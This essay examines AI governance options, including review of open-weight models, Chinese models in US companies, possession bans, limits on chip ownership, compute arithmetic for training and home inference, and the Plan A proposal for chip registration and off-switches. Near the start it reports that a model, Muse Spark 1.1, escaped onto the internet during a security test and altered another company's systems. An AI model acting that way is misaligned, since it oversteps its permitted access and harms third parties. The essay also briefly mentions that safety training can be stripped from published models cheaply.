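By August the companies had largely won. The administration set up a voluntary review programme for advanced models that apparently left out open-weight ones. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that this was a mistake. He agreed that banning open models as a class would be "a terrible idea", but thought this was no reason to exempt them from review.

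MacCarthy compared two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, version 1.1, which is closed, got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy saw no reason to give version 1.2 less scrutiny just because Meta had made a different business decision about it.

The usual reply is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answered that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. That is true, but a company that offers fine-tuning can refuse a job or close an account, while nobody supervises changes to a model stored on someone's own disk.

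MacCarthy wrote that review must come with a ban on models that fail, and that the government could enforce the ban through sites that host weights, such as Hugging Face, and cloud companies that rent out computers. These companies are few and within reach of American law. According to Gladstein, Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, so a government could now put pressure on the largest sharing site through a company that also depends on that government for export licences. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

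MacCarthy went too far when he wrote that bad actors would have to use such a platform or a cloud company. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had shared them through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to each other. No hosting company could have removed the weights. MacCarthy also listed copyright infringement among the things that governments manage to outlaw, an awkward example because Doctorow uses it as his main evidence that such laws fail.

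MacCarthy's more modest claim is easier to defend. He expects a ban to make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary users and companies, even if criminals can still find them. New York relied on the same reasoning for 3D printers, but MacCarthy's ban wouldn't put anything inside the user's machine. It would probably greatly reduce the number of people who have a forbidden model. Whether this is enough depends on how much damage the remaining few could do. He also accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign hosts, and wants China's cooperation, with access to the American market as leverage.

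### Chinese models in American companies

Governments have found it much easier to control what their own staff use. Congress passed a provision on DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, in the defence act for 2026, and it applies mainly to the government rather than private companies, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). An agency owns its computers, so it can lock or inspect them without taking control away from anyone. EFF accepted this use of attestation in 2003.

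On 20 November, Republican committee chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar released a report on private companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China had spent seven months examining how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use these models.

Airbnb told investigators that a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The model runs on servers in the United States, which the committees agreed greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one could take six months, although it could switch away from most of the others almost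 immediately. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

That makes the models hard to count. Investigators can't find them by looking at payments, because a download is free and needs no contract. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the example of Composer 2, Cursor's main model, which Anysphere built on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

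The chairs compared the models with telephone equipment from Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think models will be harder to remove because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. The comparison has some force, but DoorDash's answer weakens it, because a company that can replace most of its Chinese models almost at once is in a better position than a carrier with radios on hundreds of towers.

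*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main recommendations. The chairs want an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Bot Mutiny mentions a narrow waiver process.

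None of these measures would require locking home computers or stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer its guests. Auditors and courts would deal with false bills of materials, perhaps using fingerprinting methods that can identify modified models. The programme for American models could also do more than the bans, because companies chose Chinese models for their price and flexibility. Congress was already considering a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

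### Making possession a crime

The clearest ban on possessing AI tools comes from Britain. In February 2025 the government announced that it would make it a crime to create, possess or distribute AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It included the offence in its Crime and Policing Bill. People make these tools by further training an ordinary image model on illegal pictures, then run them on their own computers.

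Police can enforce this offence as they enforce the existing one of possessing the images, by seizing and examining a suspect's computer. The offence is also narrow, because it covers only tools made or adapted to make such images, and hardly anybody has an innocent reason to own one. Having an ordinary image model isn't an offence under this law, even though the model might be able to produce them. The law will miss many offenders, but it lets police act against someone who has the tool before they can prove which images it made.

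A ban on a popular general-purpose model would be hard to enforce. In January 2025 the US senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology, with penalties of up to twenty years in prison. Critics pointed out that downloading DeepSeek's weights might count as importing them. Many people had already downloaded them, mostly to write code or answer questions, which would not give police grounds for a warrant. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025) describes models on personal computers as "invisible to regulators". The government could prosecute the few users it happened to catch, which would deter companies and cautious people, or look for a way to search everyone's computer.

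A possession ban that almost everyone supports nearly led to something similar. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its storage service. Apple would learn about an account only after a certain number of matches. EFF and many security researchers objected that governments would demand additions to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. The episode supports Doctorow's worry about escalation, since a widely accepted ban led a company to design software that searched its customers' phones. It also suggests that escalation isn't inevitable, because the objections worked and possession of the images remained illegal.

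### Limits on chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they want to restrict hardware as well as models. In an online supplement to the book, *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they suggest making it illegal for a person to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect very few people.

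They argue that if the limit is too low, a few people will have trouble with interesting projects, but if it is too high, everyone could die. They don't claim to know that nine chips are dangerous, but they would set the limit well below any plausible danger rather than try to find the exact point where the danger begins. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible will reject this reasoning because they disagree about the risk, not about computers.

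In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, published a draft treaty with a similar threshold. Anyone could keep chips with a combined computing capacity of up to 16 H100s. Larger clusters would have to be in registered facilities that inspectors could monitor.

Both limits are based on the number of chips, whatever programs they run. A person below the limit could run any model that fits, including one a government had banned, and no software would need to check which model it was. Doctorow's first premise doesn't apply, because regulators never have to recognise a forbidden program. Even an expensive gaming PC has far less capacity than eight H100s, so regulators would mostly have to watch sales of data-centre chips and look for people who secretly combine them.

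The limits may not last. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to eventually need less computing power. Researchers could study existing models and find more efficient methods, until somebody could do dangerous work with hardware below any tolerable limit, so they also want to ban the research. If that ban failed, regulators would have to lower the limit until it included ordinary computers, or control what those computers run. Ordinary computers might also become fast enough to reach a fixed limit.

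Chips that run only signed code would limit what software can run, much as an iPhone does. In January 2024, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a related mechanism, a security module in each AI chip that could stop the chip from working without valid software or a current licence. They focused mainly on chips for data centres, whose owners are companies that inspectors can visit. A rule for those chips would therefore resemble the special controls on aircraft and reactors that Doctorow reluctantly accepted.

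In a home computer, it would be the lock he warned about. Games and scientific programs constantly send new code to the graphics chip, so somebody would have to approve all of it or allow a general exception that a chatbot could use. Code signing doesn't cover weights, so the chip would also have to check those and refuse any set that nobody had approved, including sets the owner had trained. The owner could still run a smaller model on the main processor, unless the lock covered that as well.

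## Does AI's need for scarce hardware make it an exception?

The need for scarce hardware is probably the best reason to think that Doctorow's argument doesn't apply to AI, but it works well only for training a model, and much less well for running one that somebody has already published. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from very few factories, whereas people who copied films needed only the PCs they already owned. A government that controls the chips can restrict training without having to recognise a forbidden program or put anything inside a person's laptop.

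### Why chips are easier to control than files

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) were the first to set out this case in full, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared computing hardware with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and found hardware the easiest to control.

Large collections of AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, so it needs a large building and grid connection. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can stop others from using them. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second. Their supply chain is concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced by contract factories. TSMC depends on chip-printing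 machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres.

A published model, by contrast, is hard to detect and withhold. Sastry and colleagues cite the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Detection has gaps because an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, and a satellite picture doesn't show what the machines are running. But a rule about these chips would leave nearly all computers unaffected. By the paper's estimate, only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres, and Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to exclude consumer hardware from most controls.

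### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues also compared AI chips with uranium. Mines and mills produce uranium concentrate, which enrichment plants turn into reactor fuel or, with much more enrichment, material for bombs. Factories produce chips, which data centres use to train models. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. Governments have tracked uranium for decades with export controls, serial numbers and international inspections, and no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon. Chips might be easier to track in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59.

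The paper describes where its comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium fails. Chips aren't radioactive, so detectors at a port can't find them. Enriched uranium has only a few uses, while a capable model has many, most of them harmless. A chip is also more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself.

Published weights are a much bigger problem for the comparison between chips and uranium. Someone with the design for a nuclear bomb still has to obtain enriched uranium, which is the hard part, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights already has the result of the hard part and needs only moderate expertise to use it. Enriched uranium would be similar only if anyone could copy it for free and it never ran out. The comparison therefore supports controls on chips while a model is being trained, but offers almost no support for them after the developer has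 published the weights.

### Training and answering in numbers

Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it. To produce one token of an answer, a computer uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, or about 2 operations per weight. In training, the computer makes a prediction in the same way, then does roughly twice that much additional work to calculate how to adjust the weights, for a total of about 6 operations per weight for each token of training text.

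Take a model with 70 billion weights that a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens:

- Training takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 6.3 × 10^24.
- Each token of an answer takes 2 × 70 billion operations, or 140 billion.
- An answer of 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 words, takes 140 trillion operations, or 1.4 × 10^14.

Training this model therefore takes as much arithmetic as writing 45 billion answers. A good laptop can realistically perform 10 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it could do the arithmetic for one answer in 14 seconds, but training the model would take about 20,000 years. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at 30% of their maximum speed could finish the training in about 25 days.

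Companies use most of their AI chips to run models rather than train them, because they have so many users. But each user could in principle run a copy on their own computer. Sastry and colleagues accept that a single copy of a model needs relatively little computing power, and that the computers running such copies are extremely difficult to find. Changing a model is also cheap, and they cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200.

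They concluded that governments can't rely on regulating how people use models and must also regulate training. A reply from From the New World, *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, agreed that hardware is by far the easiest thing to restrict, but took the passage about undetectable copies as evidence that they wanted extreme surveillance of engineers and published models. This looks like a misreading, since the paper says that regulating every use of a model is neither feasible nor desirable. The reply's other warning is harder to dismiss. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips, and the critic argued that governments that insist on knowing everything about an activity go on to demand control of it. A register of data-centre chips wouldn't include laptops, but a later government could extend it.

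### What fits in a home computer

For someone running a model at home, memory is usually a tighter limit than processing power. The computer has to keep the model's weights where the processor can read them quickly, and rounding the weights to fewer bits reduces the space they take. Their size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by 8.

| Weights in the model | At 16 bits each | At 4 bits each | At 2 bits each |
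|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 250 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 700 GB |

Developers often train and publish weights at 16 bits, and people who run models at home commonly round the weights to 4. Rounding to 2 bits does more damage, so people who do it usually keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. The computer also needs memory for the conversation and for its other programs.

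An ordinary laptop can therefore hold a model with 8 billion weights, and an expensive one can hold 70 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose size is in the last row, would fill the memory of almost eleven laptops with 128 GB each, even at 4 bits. An owner could leave most of the weights on a disk and read them in as needed, but a disk is far slower than memory.

Memory also limits speed. To produce each token, the processor has to read all the weights it uses from memory, so the maximum number of tokens per second is the memory's speed divided by the size of those weights. Apple's M5 Max laptop chip reads 614 GB per second, so with a 35 GB model it can produce at most about 17 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Real speeds are somewhat lower. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives 8 to 12 tokens per second for models with 70 billion weights on the previous chip,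 the M4 Max, compared with a maximum of about 16 by the same calculation.

Many newer models avoid much of this reading by using only some of their weights for each token. In these models, called mixtures of experts, most of the weights are divided into groups, and a small component called the router picks a few groups for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, so it produces 40 to 60 tokens per second on the M4 Max. It also needs less arithmetic, because it performs the 2 operations per token only for the weights in use. But the whole model still has to be in memory, since the next token may need different groups. This design suits computers that have plenty of memory but read it slowly compared with data-centre chips.

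### How far home computers are behind

The models that run on a home computer have improved quickly, though the computer has changed little. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open-weight model that would run at at least 5 tokens per second on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. The best model scored 10 in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

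The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 on such an index doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. The scores also come from unrounded models. Copies rounded to 4 bits typically score 1 to 3 points lower, and more heavily rounded copies lose a little more. Still, the improvement is large, and it came almost entirely from better models. A law freezing home computers at their 2024 capacity would have prevented very little of it.

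Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 46, takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, so an owner doesn't need 128 GB of memory to run it. Manufacturers now sell computers designed to run bigger models. In *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, Ackerman (2026) mentions desktops from Nvidia and AMD and a new family of laptops. He says the best versions are built around 128 GB, but warns that this much memory is very expensive.

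Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in 2025 that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The gap seems to have been similar in early 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, came out in February 2026 and scored about 145 on Epoch AI's combined index of abilities. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored about 147. The margins of error are several points wide, so this is only a rough check.

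The largest open-weight models are closer to the frontier, meaning the best models anyone has released. Epoch AI found that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest figures, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. But models as large as Kimi K3 need a server, so a company can be four months behind while an ordinary household is further behind.

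Such estimates may understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI pointed out that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on a forum, concludes that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the best open-weight model is further behind in cybersecurity than the four-month average for general ability. Even if the true lag for models that run on home computers is twice Epoch AI's estimate, it is only one to two years.

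Scarce hardware limits how much work a home user can get out of a model. At 15 tokens per second, a laptop generates about 1.3 million tokens a day, so a project that needed a billion tokens would take more than two years. A data centre can run thousands of copies at once, try the same problem many times, and keep the best result. Scarcity is therefore an obstacle to misuse that needs a lot of computing, but not to misuse that needs only one good answer.

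Home users also depend on companies that have data centres. Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek trained models that now run on laptops, and chose to publish them. If every such company stopped publishing, people could keep the models they had downloaded, but to get a much better one they would need a leak or a way to train it themselves.

### Training over the internet

In principle, people could pool their computers to train a model. But chips in a data centre normally exchange results after every small step of training, and home internet connections are far too slow for that. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before sending the others a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. The sites combine these changes and continue training. Google DeepMind (2026) described a system that connects distant sites at internet speeds and reported that it was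 more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization methods.

The largest pooled run that strangers could join appears to be the one that trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), about 20 participants trained it on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens, and the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026. The formula for training gives about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a thirteenth of the total for the 70-billion-weight example. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a run for a larger model, with 100 billion weights, but calls the run an early one. That run trained at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre.

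Neither project used ordinary home computers. Each Covenant participant had eight Nvidia B200s, newer data-centre chips that together match about 18 H100s. That is slightly more than anyone could keep outside a registered facility under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Pluralis, which develops software for pooled training, connected more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards over the internet, but its model had only 7.5 billion weights.

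In January 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported Epoch AI's estimate that the largest pooled runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4, a leading model from 2025. Pooled runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading companies' runs. At those rates, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI considers pooled training at that scale technically feasible, but thinks developers are unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade.

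Large companies may also divide their training between sites, because no single site can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a training run that would use ten gigawatts and about 3.7 million chips. Inspectors could hardly overlook that many chips, even if they were spread across several sites. For now, pooled training is a weak objection to controls on data centres. It would become a much stronger one if people could train a dangerous model with far less computation than the leading companies use.

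### A fixed limit doesn't stay in the same place

A fixed limit on hardware gets weaker as methods and chips improve, even if everybody obeys it. Gains from better methods come faster than gains from better chips. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every 8.4 months. In Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142 and took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released eleven months later, scored 148 and took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24, less than a fifth as many. One pair of models doesn't establish a trend, and developers can save computation by training on a better model's answers, in which case somebody else did part of the computation.

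Legal thresholds have the same problem. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. On these estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the European threshold, while Kimi K2.5, the better model, was below both.

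Suppose that 16,000 H100s can train a dangerous model in three months, and that the law lets people own 16 without registering them. Someone with 16 chips could train the same model in the same time only if training methods became 1,000 times more efficient. That would take seven years if efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, or less than four if it improved sixfold every year, which is roughly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2.5.

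Better chips would take longer to bring ordinary computers up to the limit. A top gaming card in 2025 had about a fifth of an H100's computing capacity. Sastry and colleagues reported that performance per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years. At that rate, a card of the same price would match 16 H100s in about 13 to 16 years. An unchanged limit would then apply to people who buy top gaming cards. If regulators kept lowering the limit to offset better methods, it would apply to them much sooner.

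Kembery gave the name "Big Compute" to the assumption that dangerous models need huge, visible data centres. He argued that smaller models, published weights and pooled training, among other developments, were together undermining it, and suggested that the leading models might speed this up by helping researchers find more efficient methods. Sastry and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that if governments follow their advice and leave consumer hardware alone, people will be able to do more and more risky things on ungoverned computers. Short of redesigning consumer chips, a government would need other kinds of rules for those computers.

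### The frontier moves too

Greater efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that while a model as good as GPT-4 becomes cheaper to train every year, the best model may become more expensive to train. As long as extra computation keeps producing better models, a few companies will stay ahead, and governments can regulate them through their data centres.

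This is a good reply when the danger comes from having a better model than others have. A government worried about a rival's army, for example, cares mainly about who is ahead, and an old model on a laptop doesn't change that.

Data centres' lead over home computers doesn't help when the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. If a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, it doesn't become safer because a data centre has a more capable one. Once a model like that is available and runs on home computers, the controls on chips have delayed the danger without preventing it. Sastry and colleagues largely accept this. They suggest that such controls may determine when people get an ability rather than whether they get it, and they want society to use its most powerful chips in the meantime to develop defences.

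How much the delay helps depends on how quickly those defences can be ready. Six months gives a software company with early access to a better model useful time to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything equally good. Amodei's example of a defence in biology was a vaccine, and a lag of one or two years between data centres and home computers may not be long enough to develop one.

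## Can control stay at chip factories and data centres?

If limits on data centres only delay a dangerous model's arrival on home computers, governments will be tempted to restrict home computers too. The most detailed public plan for avoiding this is *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. The scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

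### Registering the chips

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They first take joint control of new chips, which come from very few factories. Then they trace existing chips through electricity use and sales records, and move them to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox similarly write in a podcast summary that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

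Alexander lists the rules in a second essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026):

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Companies that buy AI chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
- Data centres register and must show that they are secure against cyber-attack.
- Data centres that train models publish basic facts, such as the size of each training run, and prove that they are running the code they claim to be running.
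- The chips eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either country halt their work at any time. Cruder off-switches would do until that is ready.

The off-switch is meant to deter cheating. If one country finds the other breaking the deal, it can stop the other's chips, and it knows the other can do the same in return.

Proving what code a data centre runs is technically the hardest of these. Researchers have proposed copying the traffic on the cables between chips, repeating random samples of the work on a trusted machine, and checking that the results match. Results can differ slightly even when the operator is honest, because chips don't always round numbers in the same order.

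Inspectors would examine programs, but only on the premises of registered companies. This is similar to the case of aircraft software, which Doctorow reluctantly treated as an exception. None of the measures on this list would apply to laptops, but they would affect some hobbyists. One reader of Alexander's essay builds home computers from old server parts, which are cheap once companies have finished with them. Alexander reassures readers that a computer costing less than $40,000 can't contain an H100, but that is the price of a new one. The rule on resale would keep used AI chips out of people's homes however cheap they became.

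### Ending new open-weight models

The plan also stops companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom, but says it involves no surveillance, because nobody would search for models people already have. He thinks the ban might not change much. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and if a model costs $10 billion in 2030, few companies will want to give it away.

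In exchange, companies would have to publish the research behind their models, so that any company with enough chips could build something comparable. The plan forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread across three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander is less confident, pointing out that a government could adopt the ban on open weights without the duty to publish research.

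Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that Plan A is presented as close to mandatory open source while calling for a ban on open weights. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) replies that people can check training code and data for hidden purposes much more easily than they can check weights. It adds that a criminal needs far less computing power to remove the refusals from a finished model than to train a new one from published code.

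That is a good reason to think published research is safer than published weights, but it also means the research is useless to someone with a laptop. A rival company or a middle-sized country can use a published training method to catch up, but Gladstein's dissident can't use it to ask an AI a question in private.

One of the authors told a critic on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban. When another reader said that terrorists would then use open models to engineer pandemics, an author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst. Without the ban, the plan therefore depends on those defences being ready in time.

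### The comparison with Xanax

Several critics called the chip rules Orwellian. Alexander replies that the rules resemble those for controlled medicines in America, such as the anxiety drug Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can read. Patients and doctors put up with forms and occasional shortages, but a month's supply costs about $14, and nobody thinks the system has produced a dictatorship. Alexander guesses that the plan would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. The plan might raise chip prices by a few per cent, but the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year.

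He contrasts this with the ban on cocaine, whose enforcement led to police raids, street searches and drug cartels. But the same American law, the Controlled Substances Act, covers both drugs. Xanax can be controlled quietly mainly because most of the supply comes from licensed factories, which inspectors can visit. Enforcement against cocaine is violent because the suppliers are smugglers serving a large market, out of inspectors' reach. AI chips are like Xanax, since nobody can make an H100 in a hidden laboratory. Weights are more like cocaine, except that anyone who has a copy can make another for free. The comparison therefore supports Alexander on chips, but suggests that trying to remove published models from circulation would lead to much uglier enforcement.

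The medicine rules also apply to patients, who commit a crime if they have Xanax without a prescription. Plan A has no equivalent rule for ordinary people, because they don't buy data-centre chips.

Alexander also argues that people already live with more monitoring than the plan would add. He writes that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify who their customers are, ensure that those customers verify their own customers, and have an outside laboratory confirm each chip's performance. He says hardly anyone noticed. He adds that banks know which businesses their customers buy from, even for small purchases, and report suspicious payments to the government.

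This shows that critics have been inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the monitoring is harmless. Banking also shows how a rule can spread without anybody voting to extend it. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. The government has kept that figure for more than fifty years while prices have risen about sevenfold, so the rule now covers transactions worth much less in real terms. A fixed limit on computing power would similarly cover more hardware as chips improved.

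### Who else could use the off-switch?

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) collects many of the objections. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and technology investor, accepted that the plan was meant to prevent dictatorship but said its proposals "violate at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", which protect speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Mowshowitz, who doesn't endorse the plan, answered that American governments already restrict people far more than the plan would, and for worse reasons. He thought Naam was comparing the plan with an imaginary world in which nobody restricts AI and nothing goes wrong.

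Krier's more specific version of the objection is that the plan's inspections are designed to catch countries that break the deal, not governments that abuse it. Network taps and the power to shut down most of the world's training would be very useful to a repressive state. This is Doctorow's fourth premise applied to data centres.

The authors replied that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to. The president can also take over a company's production under emergency law or block a model with export controls. They argued that the taps spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what only Washington can see now.

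That answers Krier on what a determined government could do, but not on how easily it could do it. At present, officials who want a company's records normally have to give a reason, and the company can fight the demand in court. A permanent tap would give them the same information without a new request each time. This matters much more if the tap records readable copies of people's questions than if it records only total computing power, which reveals little about anyone.

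The LessWrong critic found a different gap in the plan, which explains how each country could stop the other's chips but has no procedure for deciding when to do so. In the scenario, countries ban a training method if most of them consider it unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. The critic pointed out that a government might shut down chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by shutting down both countries' chips. One of the authors replied that they had debated how much structure to add, and that even this loose arrangement would be better than none.

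Another reader argued that every plan for sharing power has a similar version without the safeguards, and that the governments in charge would always prefer that version. An author replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments watching each other are less dangerous than one. Both points are plausible. Safeguards that help foreign governments are likely to survive because those governments can retaliate if someone removes them, but safeguards for private citizens lack that protection.

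### When there are too many home computers

The plan leaves today's consumer hardware alone because there isn't enough of it in any one place to matter. Alexander reports the plan's estimate that training one leading model would take about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. No company or government could assemble that many in secret.

But if factories were on course to make about twice as much consumer hardware as they do now, the plan would consider capping production, with permits that manufacturers could trade, or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI. It could also combine the two by capping only ordinary chips. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, though an economic boom driven by AI could make that happen sooner. Alexander says buyers would at most pay a tax, and would never need a licence.

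The estimate of 5 to 10% also depends on training methods. If the computation needed for a given model keeps halving every 8.4 months, it will fall tenfold in a little over two years, and training the same model will then take only 0.5 to 1% of the world's devices. This is partly why the plan also includes measures to slow research into better methods.

Some readers were more worried by the redesign than by anything else in the plan. The one who builds computers from server parts wrote that he feared having a chip that controlled what he could do with it, not losing his laptop. He already avoided Nvidia's cards because of the company's limit on cryptocurrency mining. Another reader asked what a chip that can't train AI would be, since AI and graphics both consist mostly of multiplication and addition. Others replied that data-centre chips are specialised, and that regulators could restrict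 those without restricting the rest. They are right about today's chips, but the redesign is meant for a future in which ordinary chips have become good enough.

### Can a chip be bad only at training?

A chip can't distinguish training from inference by single instructions, because both are mostly the same kind of multiplication. Training needs about three times as much of it per token. But the two jobs strain different parts of the chip, so a designer could slow one more than the other by leaving out certain features.

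The fast connection between chips is the easiest part to leave out. Chips training a 70-billion-weight model together in the ordinary way have to exchange about 140 gigabytes after every step. Data-centre chips can do this in under a second, but a home connection uploading at 100 megabits per second would need about three hours. Games and home chatbots usually run on one chip, so they don't need such links. Nvidia has already dropped its fast link from its gaming cards.

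This saving is unavailable because home computers already lack fast links, and the estimate of 5 to 10% already allows for how badly they work together. A redesign would have to remove something else.

Chip designers could restrict memory, because training a model takes much more of it than running one. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, the planned change to it, and running averages of earlier changes. Running a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits takes half a byte per weight. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 128 gigabytes to train and 4 to run, so a 32-gigabyte limit would obstruct training it but still allow people to run it. The limit would also prevent people from running larger models, and it wouldn't stop anyone from splitting the training between several machines or adjusting an existing model by training a small set of extra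 weights.

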